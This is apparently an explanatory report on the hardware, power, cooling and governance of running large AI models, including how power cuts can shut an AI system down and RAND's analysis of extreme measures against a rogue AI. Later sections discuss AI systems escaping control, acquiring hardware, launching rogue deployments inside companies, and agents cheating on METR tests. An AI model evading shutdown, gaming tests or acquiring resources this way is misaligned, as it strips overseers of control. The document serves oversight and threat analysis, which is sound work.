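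Air cooling is impractical for a full rack. Removing 136 kW at the same temperature rise would take nearly ten times as much air, which would have to blow through the front of the rack at about 18 km/h. Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so manufacturers cool these racks by pumping liquid through metal plates on the chips. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists liquid cooling as mandatory for them.

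According to Lenovo, liquid removes 118 kW of heat from its 72-accelerator rack and air removes 18 kW. If the liquid warms by 10 °C as it passes through, the rack needs a flow of about 170 litres per minute. The 18 kW removed by air is more than the entire heat output of the eight-accelerator server, so a liquid-cooled rack still needs substantial air conditioning.

The building doesn't need its own supply of chilled water. Supermicro sells a cabinet that stands beside the rack and transfers up to 200 kW from the liquid to the room's air. Meta uses a similar method because it designed its data centre for air-cooled machines. It places two cooling racks next to each rack of 36 accelerators, so cooling takes up most of the floor space in each group. The building still has to remove the heat from the room.

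Cooling should be sized for the hottest day of the year. Power use at Meta's site rose in summer and exceeded the planned level for short periods.

### UPS, batteries and generators

Backup power usually combines batteries with a generator, because batteries respond immediately but store little energy, and a generator can run for days but takes time to start.

The first layer of backup power is the uninterruptible power supply. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the standby type, which passes mains power straight through until it detects a disturbance, then switches to its battery. The switch takes a few thousandths of a second, and the computer's own power supply normally stores enough energy to keep the computer running during that time. More expensive models always run the load through the battery circuit, so power is not interrupted.

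A UPS typically lasts a few minutes at full load. That is enough for a generator to start, which takes about 10 to 30 seconds, or for the machine to finish its current requests, save its records and shut down. Extra batteries extend the time:

hours = usable battery energy in kWh ÷ load in kW

A common home battery holds 13.5 kWh. It would run the desktop build for about 17 hours (13.5 kWh ÷ 0.8 kW), the server for just under an hour, and the 64-accelerator system for 6 to 7 minutes.

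The formula covers only energy, but the battery must also deliver enough power. A home battery of this size can typically supply 5 to 12 kW, so running the server, even briefly, would take two or three. The formula uses "usable" energy because lead-acid batteries in particular deliver much less than their rated energy when drained within minutes.

For anything longer than a few hours, a diesel generator is usually the practical choice. It burns about 0.3 litres per kWh:

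litres = load in kW × hours × 0.3

| | Desktop build | Eight-accelerator server | 64-accelerator system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load with cooling | 1.1 kW | 19 kW | 140 kW |
| One 13.5 kWh battery | 12 hours | 43 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Diesel for 24 hours | 8 litres | 140 litres | 1,000 litres |
| Batteries for 24 hours | 2 | 34 | 250 |

The desktop would probably need somewhat more fuel, because small generators are less efficient. For the largest system, a thousand litres of diesel fit in a tank about the size of a pallet, while 250 home batteries would fill a room and cost far more than the generator.

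A generator can run for weeks if tankers keep bringing fuel, but it stops when the fuel runs out, so standards for data centres set a minimum amount to keep on site. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres in four tiers of reliability, requires enough for 12 hours at full design load in every tier. For the 64-accelerator system, that is about 500 litres. The 2005 edition of TIA-942, an American standard, set the minimum at 8 hours for its lowest level and 96 hours for its highest, which would be about 4,000 litres for the same system. These standards bind only operators who want certification or whose customers insist on it, so a company with one server in a back room doesn't have to keep any fuel.

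### Running off the grid

A solar installation has to collect enough energy each day and store enough for nights and bad weather. In a sunny region, 1 kW of panels produces about 4 kWh a day on average and covers about 5 square metres. The table also includes enough battery storage for two days without sun.

| | Desktop build | Eight-accelerator server | 64-accelerator system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per day, with cooling | 26 kWh | 460 kWh | 3,400 kWh |
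| Solar panels | 7 kW | 115 kW | 840 kW |
| Panel area | 35 m² | 570 m² | 4,200 m² |
| Batteries | 50 kWh | 900 kWh | 6,700 kWh |

The first system fits on the roof of a family house. The second needs an area of about two tennis courts. The third needs more than half a football pitch and the equivalent of 500 home batteries.

In northern Europe, the same panels may produce 1 kWh or less per kilowatt on a December day. Cooling needs little energy then, but the owner would still need about four times as many panels, most of which would not be needed in summer. A smaller array with a diesel generator for the dark months is usually cheaper, but it makes the site dependent on fuel deliveries again.

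### Common failures

Many backup systems that seem adequate fail in the first real power cut. One reason is that the owner sized the UPS for the average load. Suppose a server averages 9 kW over a working day and has a 10 kW UPS. If several users send long prompts at once, the accelerators can push the server towards 14.5 kW. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes jumps of this kind that take less than a thousandth of a second and come close to the equipment's full rating. An overloaded UPS may shut down and cut power to the server, even if the battery is full.

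Large sites have more leeway in sizing their electrical equipment. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of operation at a 1 MW inference data centre with 284 machines, and its total draw never exceeded 0.8 MW, even when every machine was in use. They suggest that such a site could use smaller electrical equipment. Doing the same for a single server would be risky, because it has no other machines to average out its peaks. Patel and colleagues, whose earlier measurements the paper cites, found that large clusters had about 21% of their power to spare during inference but only 3% during training, because all the accelerators peak together in training.

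Buyers can also choose too small a UPS because manufacturers often rate them in kilovolt-amperes, which is a larger number than the kilowatts they can deliver. A 15 kVA model with a power factor of 0.9 supplies 13.5 kW, slightly too little for the server.

Owners can also overestimate the protection that redundant power supplies provide. The DGX B300 has twelve and needs six, so an owner can connect six to one supply line and six to another. Each line normally carries about 7 kW but has to carry all 14.5 kW if the other fails, so a 10 kW line is too small. If both lines run to the same UPS, the arrangement offers no protection when that UPS fails.

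Leaving the cooling off the backup circuit is probably the most damaging mistake. During a power cut, the server keeps running on its UPS and producing 14.5 kW of heat, enough to warm the air in a closed 50-cubic-metre room by 10 °C in about 40 seconds. Walls and furniture absorb some of the heat and stretch this to several minutes, but the server will still slow down or switch itself off long before a large battery is empty. A liquid-cooled rack also needs its pumps on backup power, and it overheats even sooner without them.

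Stored diesel goes stale as water and microbes build up in the tank, and after six to twelve months it may clog the generator's filters. Operators treat the fuel, test it and replace it on a schedule. Lead-acid UPS batteries typically wear out within three to five years, and a weak one may appear normal until it has to carry a load.

The automatic switch between mains and generator can also fail, and starting the generator every month without a load doesn't show that it can carry one. The only convincing test is to turn off the mains at a planned time with the real system running. Many owners put this off because they worry that the system will go down, but that risk is a good reason to run the test while technicians are in the building.

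### What a power cut does to an AI system

If the power goes out and there is no working backup, the system stops within a fraction of a second and loses everything in memory, including any answer the model was writing. The files on the drives survive, but a file being written at that moment may be damaged, which is the main reason to shut down cleanly even if nobody needs the system during the outage.

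The desktop build may be a partial exception, because Optane modules keep their contents without power in one of their two modes. The software would still have to restart and find the data.

When the power returns, the system comes back only if something restarts it. Several things have to happen in order:

- The machine turns on, either because its settings tell it to do so when power returns or because someone presses the button.
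- The operating system starts and opens the drives. An encrypted drive may need a password.
- A start-up script launches the program that runs the model, which loads the weights. This takes minutes or hours, depending on the drives.
- If the system is an agent, another program reopens its saved notes and gives it the unfinished task.

If one step in the recovery sequence is missing, the machine powers on but does nothing. Owners who want a system to recover unattended should test the whole sequence, because it is easy to forget a script that someone once started by hand.

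A power cut pauses the system but deletes nothing. A well-prepared system can resume its task the same day without human help. To stop it permanently, an overseer has to prevent the restart by keeping the power off, removing the drives or changing the start-up settings.

Servers also have a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets an administrator turn the machine on and off over a network. On the DGX B300, the controller stays available even when too few power supplies are working to start the server. This is convenient for maintenance, but anyone who has the controller's password can turn the server back on after a remote shutdown. If an intruder or the AI system may have obtained that password, somebody has to disconnect the power by hand.

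### Cutting power as a means of shutdown

Cutting the power stops the software, however capable it is, because no program runs on a chip without electricity. The person doing it has to know where the machine is and cut the supply at the right point.

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off switch, usually a red button near the door. It mainly protects firefighters and anyone who might touch live equipment. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code requires such a disconnect in computer rooms that use the article's more flexible wiring rules. It must cut power to all the electronic equipment and its dedicated cooling, and disconnect the UPS battery from its load. Other rooms may have no such switch, and some operators avoid installing one where they can because people press it by accident.

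An operator can also cut power with circuit breakers, turning off one server or rack while leaving the others running. Electricians routinely padlock a breaker in the off position while they work on a circuit, and the same padlock would keep an AI system off until whoever holds the key agreed to restart it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give switching off AI chips an important role in international agreements on AI. They assume that all AI accelerators are in known, monitored facilities. If inspectors can't establish what some of the chips are doing, the operator turns those chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. They expect this to remain reliable even if all the more sophisticated monitoring methods fail.

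A shutdown is also fairly easy to verify, unlike deletion. An inspector can see that a breaker is open and use a meter to confirm that no current flows. Barnett suggests that states that distrust each other's monitoring could disconnect their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Chips without power earn nothing, so governments would probably agree to this only if they considered the danger very serious.

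Cutting the supply from outside the building is much less reliable, because backup systems are designed to keep the site running through an outage. If the electricity company disconnects a well-equipped site, the UPS takes over and the generator starts. The Uptime Institute's minimum fuel reserve keeps the site running for another 12 hours. A 1,000-litre tank would last the 64-accelerator system about a day, the eight-accelerator server a week and the desktop build around four months. The smallest installation is therefore the hardest to stop from outside, though it can also do by far the least work in that time. A site with enough solar panels and batteries may be unaffected by the cut.

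Vercellino and colleagues mention that after a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia in 2024, 1.5 GW of data-centre load disappeared from the grid within 82 seconds. Automatic switches move such loads off the mains to protect the equipment. An electricity company's meters would show demand collapsing, but not whether the computers had stopped.

To stop a site quickly, someone has to disconnect the equipment downstream of the UPS and the generator, which normally requires being inside the building or having the operator's cooperation. An authority without access or cooperation would have to cut the mains, block fuel deliveries and wait for the generator to run out of fuel.

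### RAND's assessment of extreme options

Cutting the power at one site does not affect copies of the same model elsewhere. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the most extreme version of this problem, in which an AI system outside human control has spread, or is about to spread, to computers around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. The paper examines three options the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

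The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

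Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The pulse would be more likely to damage the electricity grid, in which case data centres with generators could keep operating after many of the people needed to respond to the crisis no longer can. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

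The second option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI system can't spread further or coordinate its copies. One way is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Another is to turn off the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables.

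All these methods would cause enormous harm to hospitals, banks and everyone else who depends on the internet. And as Vermeer points out, they would only contain the AI system, not stop it, since local copies would keep running.

The third option is to release other software against the AI system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the AI system needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI system. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. Restricting such a program enough to keep it under human control may leave it too weak to defeat the AI system, but without those restrictions it could become a second problem of the same kind.

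Vermeer concludes that the existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer also concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, since actions by one country at short notice are risky and probably insufficient. Because there may be no good response, Vermeer considers it extremely important to prevent such a situation.

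The paper presents its analysis as preliminary, and its pessimistic conclusions apply to a narrow case. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says these would probably be better wherever the authorities can identify specific targets. That seems right, because when people know which building the system is in, switching off a breaker can stop it with almost none of the damage that wider measures would cause. Stopping the system is harder when nobody knows where it is or the owner refuses to cooperate.

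RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, which a single site can start planning today. Much of the power plan could fit on one page: who may order a shutdown, which breakers to open downstream of the UPS and generator, who holds the padlock key, and who has to agree before anyone turns the system back on.

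## How far hardware needs limit unauthorised operation

Unauthorised operation means running an AI system in breach of a law, agreement or licence, or in defiance of its developer's control. Hardware requirements do little to stop someone from running a single copy of a large model, since the desktop build costs only several thousand dollars. They limit how much work unauthorised copies can do much more tightly, and they limit the training of a new model most of all.

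### Three kinds of unauthorised operation

The simplest case is a person or company running a model they have no right to run, such as someone who has stolen the weights or a large company selling access to K3 without the agreement its licence requires. These users need the same hardware as lawful ones. An individual willing to wait for answers can use the desktop build, while a business that wants them at normal speed needs the eight-accelerator server. Most individuals can't afford the server, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so a stolen one may need more hardware than K3 does.

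An AI system operating outside its developer's control also has to run on somebody's machine. The desktop build could hold one copy, but would probably run it too slowly for the system to achieve much if people were trying to find and stop it. The smallest useful installation is therefore more like the eight-accelerator server.

How many accelerators a firm or state needs in an undeclared cluster depends on what the cluster is for. The 64-accelerator system is enough to run an existing model for a few dozen busy agents, but Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators.

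| Case | Smallest useful installation | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person running a model without permission | Desktop build | Several thousand dollars | 0.8 kW |
| A business running a model without permission | Eight-accelerator server | $300,000 or more | 14.5 kW |
| An AI system outside its developer's control, a few copies | Eight-accelerator server | $300,000 or more | 14.5 kW |
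| An AI system outside its developer's control, a thousand busy agents | 900 to 1,700 accelerators | $34 million to $64 million | 1.6 to 3.1 MW |
| An undeclared cluster that runs existing models | 64-accelerator system | $2.4 million or more | 120 kW |
| An undeclared cluster that trains a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators | $375 million to $3.75 billion | 18 to 180 MW |

The larger figures are rough because they assume $37,500 and 1.8 kW per accelerator. Even so, the smallest and largest rows differ by a factor of tens of thousands or more in both cost and power. A rule that works well against secret training may therefore do nothing to stop someone from running a stolen model at home.

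An inspector can't tell from the hardware whether its use is authorised. A server running stolen weights looks the same as one running K3 lawfully, so the inspector still has to establish which model is on it and who is allowed to use it.

### Why training needs so much more hardware

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The number of tokens differs far more. An answer may have a few hundred, while developers train large models on tens of trillions.

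Suppose a developer trains a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The total is:

operations = 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion = about 1.9 × 10²⁵

An H100 does up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. By Nvidia's published speeds, the B300 accelerator in the eight-accelerator server is about 2.25 times as fast. If training reaches 40% of peak speed, the arithmetic alone takes:

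| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-accelerator server | 18 | About 80 years |
| 64-accelerator system | 144 | About 10 years |
| 10,000 accelerators of the same type | 22,500 | About 24 days |

The server that would take 80 years to train this model can write a 500-word answer with it in about six seconds.

In practice, neither of the smaller installations could train the model. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, because it stores adjustments and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need about 45 TB, and the 64-accelerator system has only 18 TB.

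Because of this gap, most proposals for controlling AI concentrate on training. Barnett describes a plan in which governments would prohibit training above a certain amount of computing but let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that these aren't catastrophically dangerous. If a developer created a model that dangerous, governments would also have to monitor inference, either by looking for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Barnett thinks a model that dangerous could very likely run on a cluster too small for the plan to monitor.

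The gap may also be narrowing, because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that matches one trained with 10²⁶ by doing more computing for each answer. This weakens rules based on the amount of computing used in training. But a user with one slow machine can't do much of the extra computing. Barnett similarly argues that dangerous uses that need a great deal of inference may be practical only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

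### The concentrated supply of chips

A few companies make the parts of an accelerator. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Cooperating governments could track every new accelerator from the factory to the building where its owner installs it and, as a last resort, could halt production.

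Accelerators already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to small known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

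A million accelerators would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, although many are older chips with less memory. That is far more than anyone needs to run a model without permission. For an undeclared training cluster, the figure is more useful as an upper limit, because one owner is unlikely to have most of the missing chips.

The desktop build is outside this kind of control. Its gaming cards, used server memory and ordinary processor are sold in much larger markets. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis.

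### Which controls are law

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on someone running a model locally |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on advanced chips | In force since 2022 | Fewer and slower accelerators in restricted countries |
| US ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Bill in Congress | Would put a stricter limit into law for at least 18 months |
| Location checks on exported US chips | Bill in Congress | None while the chip stays where it should be |
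| International register of chips | Proposal | Would record who has each accelerator and where |
| Customer checks by US cloud companies | Ordered in 2023; order revoked in 2025 | None, because the owner isn't renting |
| EU threshold for training, 10²⁵ operations | In force | None for someone who only runs the model |
| Limit on the size of unmonitored clusters | Proposal | Depends on the size of the installation |

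Of the laws in the table, only the export controls directly affect who can get the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the United States introduced them in October 2022 and extended them a year later. Performance thresholds determine which chips face export restrictions, and the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. But they give officials no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold or who uses it.

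This is a serious weakness because smuggling is common. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that large-scale smuggling undermines export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an illegal trade worth billions of dollars, with vendors at a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s.

Even perfectly enforced export controls would not stop a Chinese organisation from running K3. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Washington still allows some sales of the H200, and 16 of these chips can hold K3's original files. Huawei's accelerators are another option. These controls probably do more to limit how many copies a restricted country can run and how large a model it can train.

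Congress may soon tighten the rules. Faisal writes that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The chip bills are likely to become law but haven't yet.

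The tougher rules could strain relations between the United States and China. China's government denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Most proposals for an international limit on AI depend on the two countries enforcing it together, which will be harder if they are disputing chip controls.

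### Registers and location checks

A register would list each accelerator with its owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a register. No such register exists, and the closest measure in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which would help officials check whether exported chips are still where they should be.

The bill would allow several methods of tracking chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, statements from the company, and location signals sent by the chip itself. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately said they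 could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and "periodic" site audits would meet the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections only work if they come at random or with very little notice. The objection seems right, and this is standard practice in nuclear inspections. An amendment proposed in June (Huizenga, 2026) begins with an official assessment of the possible mechanisms, so the final law may be slower or weaker than the committee's version.

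The committee's text covers chips that a company exports or transfers abroad, but not chips that stay in the United States. Location checks also show only where a chip is, so they would help with smuggled accelerators but hardly at all with a stolen model on a server at its declared location.

More ambitious designs would measure a chip's work and stop it if there were no valid licence. Ansari rates these designs as still needing research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the companies started now, that point would not come until mid-2032 at the earliest.

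### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can check who its customers are, as a bank does. The US government ordered such checks on foreign customers in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, but revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the checks straightforward for any one company. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that companies add up each customer's use of accelerators and raise a warning as it approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Coordination is difficult because no company can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

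Customer checks matter for local operation mainly as an alternative to selling the hardware. Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. Those buyers would lose privacy and independence from a provider, the main reasons for buying a server. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machine, for example, would have to trust a cloud company because of what another buyer might do. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks.

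### Testing the three installations against a cluster limit

Thresholds for training don't apply to someone who only runs a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. On the estimate above, a model like K3 would exceed that threshold, but someone who downloads and runs it would have none of those duties. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach don't address inference.

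A cluster limit applies to hardware regardless of how its owner uses it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would count chips together if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same task, so three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count as one cluster.

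The limit is low because the agreement bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to perform that many. The 64-accelerator system would take about 200 days, so the ban would be much easier to break if the limit let that system go unmonitored.

Other proposals set far higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list them in operations per second, and dividing by the H100's 989 trillion gives a rough comparison:

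| Rule | Limit, H100-equivalents | Desktop build (0.3) | Eight-accelerator server (18) | 64-accelerator system (144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreement: monitoring | 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | About 100 | No | No | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human*: licence | About 1,000 | No | No | No |
| *A Narrow Path*: ban | About 10,000 | No | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*: ban | About 100,000 | No | No | No |
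| US Executive Order 14110: reporting, revoked | About 100,000 | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the rule would cover the installation. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are 2025 proposals for international control of AI.

Most of these limits target training and do not cover any hardware an ordinary company would buy to run a model. That is reasonable if the main danger is a new, more powerful model, but they leave little control over a dangerous model that already exists. Even *A Narrow Path* would let someone run full-quality K3 on one server without a licence.

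The 16-chip limit only just covers the server, and it would also affect many lawful owners. An office that bought an eight-accelerator server for confidential documents would have to move it to a monitored facility, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying one. Lowering the limit covers more unauthorised operation but also quickly increases the number of ordinary businesses affected.

### What a memory limit adds

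The proposed agreement's separate memory limit of 1,280 GB (16 × 80 GB) matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. The H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic but has 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s therefore reach but don't exceed the computing limit, so it doesn't cover them. Their combined 2,256 GB of memory is well over the memory limit, and they can run K3 from its original files.

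| Installation | Accelerator memory | Over 1,280 GB? | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop build | 48 GB | No | Compressed K3, very slowly |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | No | Compressed K3 at useful speed |
| Sixteen H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes | Full-quality K3 |
| Eight-accelerator server | 2,304 GB | Yes | Full-quality K3 at useful speed |
| 64-accelerator system | 18,432 GB | Yes | Full-quality K3 for many users |

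K3's original files take up 1,560 GB, so no cluster under the 1,280 GB limit can hold them entirely in accelerator memory. For a model of this size, the limit comes close to banning anyone from running the full-quality version quickly without monitoring.

Compression weakens the rule. QuantTrio's 965 GB version fits on eight H200s, and Unsloth's smallest version is 594 GB. A limit of about 600 GB would deal with most compressed versions, but it would also cover an ordinary server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB. Limits of this kind also do little about smaller models, which keep getting better.

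Barnett mentions a memory limit for a different purpose, to stop people from training a large model across many small sites that each stay under the computing limit. The memory limit suits this purpose better because it is nearly 30 times stricter for training than for running a model. Each training site normally has to hold its own copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds 80 billion parameters. For inference at about 4 bits per parameter, the same memory holds roughly 2.3 trillion.

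Slow machines fall outside both limits. The desktop build, for example, holds most of its copy of K3 in Optane modules and RAM, which don't count as accelerator memory, and its two cards add up to a third of an H100. A regulator could count RAM too, but many ordinary database servers have more than a terabyte of it, so the rule would cover a huge number of machines unrelated to AI.

Leaving slow machines out is less of a loophole than it may seem. If each desktop handled one long coding session a day, 57 would be needed to match the server, with a combined 2,736 GB of accelerator memory and about 17 H100-equivalents. Together in one building, they would exceed both limits.

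### Could an AI system get its own hardware?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system outside its developer's control could obtain enough hardware to matter. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, found no decisive barrier to AI agents acquiring hardware on a large scale, though METR's researchers disagreed about how likely this was. Barnett also expects that future systems might be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Many such systems might be harmless, but Barnett thinks shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult.

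The cost of the hardware doesn't look like a decisive barrier either. At the largest cloud companies' price of about $1.80 per accelerator per hour, eight accelerators cost about $126,000 a year. That is enough to run about five agents continuously, at around $25,000 each. Smaller customers pay more, but an agent that can do a software engineer's work could probably earn several times that, although it is unclear whether people would knowingly pay such an agent.

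Hardware needs probably make an unauthorised AI system easier to stop as it grows, because more copies need more machines, more money and more dealings with people who might report them. A thousand busy agents, for example, would draw as much electricity as a small data centre. The limit is much weaker for five agents on one server, which is about the size of an ordinary company's installation.

Another reply is that lawful users will always have far more computing power. The 900 to 1,700 accelerators that a thousand agents need are less than 0.01% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. To get even 1%, an AI system would need about 200,000 accelerators, worth $7.5 billion, and lawful users would still have 99 times as many. They would also have newer models, so a system that couldn't improve itself would probably fall behind within months.

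These replies give good reasons to doubt that an AI system running on stolen or rented machines could out-compete its developers, but weaker reasons to think that people could get rid of it. Even those who worry most about the problem don't generally expect such systems to control a large share of the world's accelerators. The main disagreement is about whether a few copies could survive for a long time and do serious damage, which depends more on what the model can do than on how many chips it has.

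Evidence about the models themselves goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control, but were getting better at working autonomously. Developers have since released several generations of models, so this judgement now offers little reassurance.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI models could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, without leaving the developer's data centre. It suggests that a model could have a motive to do this even if it didn't want to escape, because developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and more computing power could help with that. METR reports that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. The barriers to buying hardware don't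 apply inside an AI company, where thousands of suitable accelerators are already running. The company's own records of what each accelerator is doing are therefore a much more important control there than any export rule or cluster limit.

Lawful users also keep their advantage only if they continue to use it. If governments slowed AI development because the risks looked too high, lawful developers would stop pulling ahead, but an AI system outside anyone's control might not slow down. Governments able to enforce a slowdown could probably also cut off most of that system's access to new accelerators, and its old ones would gradually wear out. However, the chips already in circulation might stay useful for years, and a few would be enough to keep a copy of the system running.

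## Which physical signs reveal an AI installation

Anyone who can buy satellite images can find a large AI data centre, even if its owner says nothing about it. A site the size of the 64-accelerator system looks like an ordinary small business from outside, so an overseer needs records or an informant to find it. Sites seem to become recognisable in satellite images at around 10 MW, although there is little evidence for that figure.

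### Cooling plant and satellite images

Large data centres are usually identifiable by their cooling equipment, because equipment that removes many megawatts of heat extends outside the building. According to TechSpot's report on Epoch AI's map of large American AI sites, it typically stands around the edge of the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then studying images, permits and company disclosures for each one. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can use, then uses that power and the type of chip to estimate computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents for one operational site in Nebraska.

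An image shows a site's size but little about its use. The Omaha page lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI also expects to miss some sites because no news report or database mentions them. It notes that the many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

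Thermal images can show whether a site is running, since a finished building and its chillers look much the same in an ordinary photograph whether the computers are on or off. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers thermal satellite images that reveal when a data centre starts operating. That is plausible for a large site, but the page is an advertisement. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is hard to believe, because thick cloud blocks the infrared light that thermal cameras need.

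### How the signs fade as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten examine what an overseer could see at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, allowing about 1 kW for each.

At 10,000, the site draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. An ordinary office of that size needs perhaps 0.2 MW of cooling, so the data centre has roughly 50 times the cooling of a comparable office. Cooling towers of any kind are also rare on smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had one, against 3% of the rest. But 3% of several million buildings is still more than 150,000, so an analyst has to look for a cooling plant that is far too big for its building, rather than for any cooling tower.

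A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. About 3% of American commercial buildings, roughly 180,000, have central chillers, which is too many to inspect.

At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container cooled by a few outdoor air-conditioning units. Such units serve 43% of American commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing outside distinguishes the site.

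| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from above | Comparable sites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Very large cooling plant on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide | The smallest frontier training clusters are somewhat larger |
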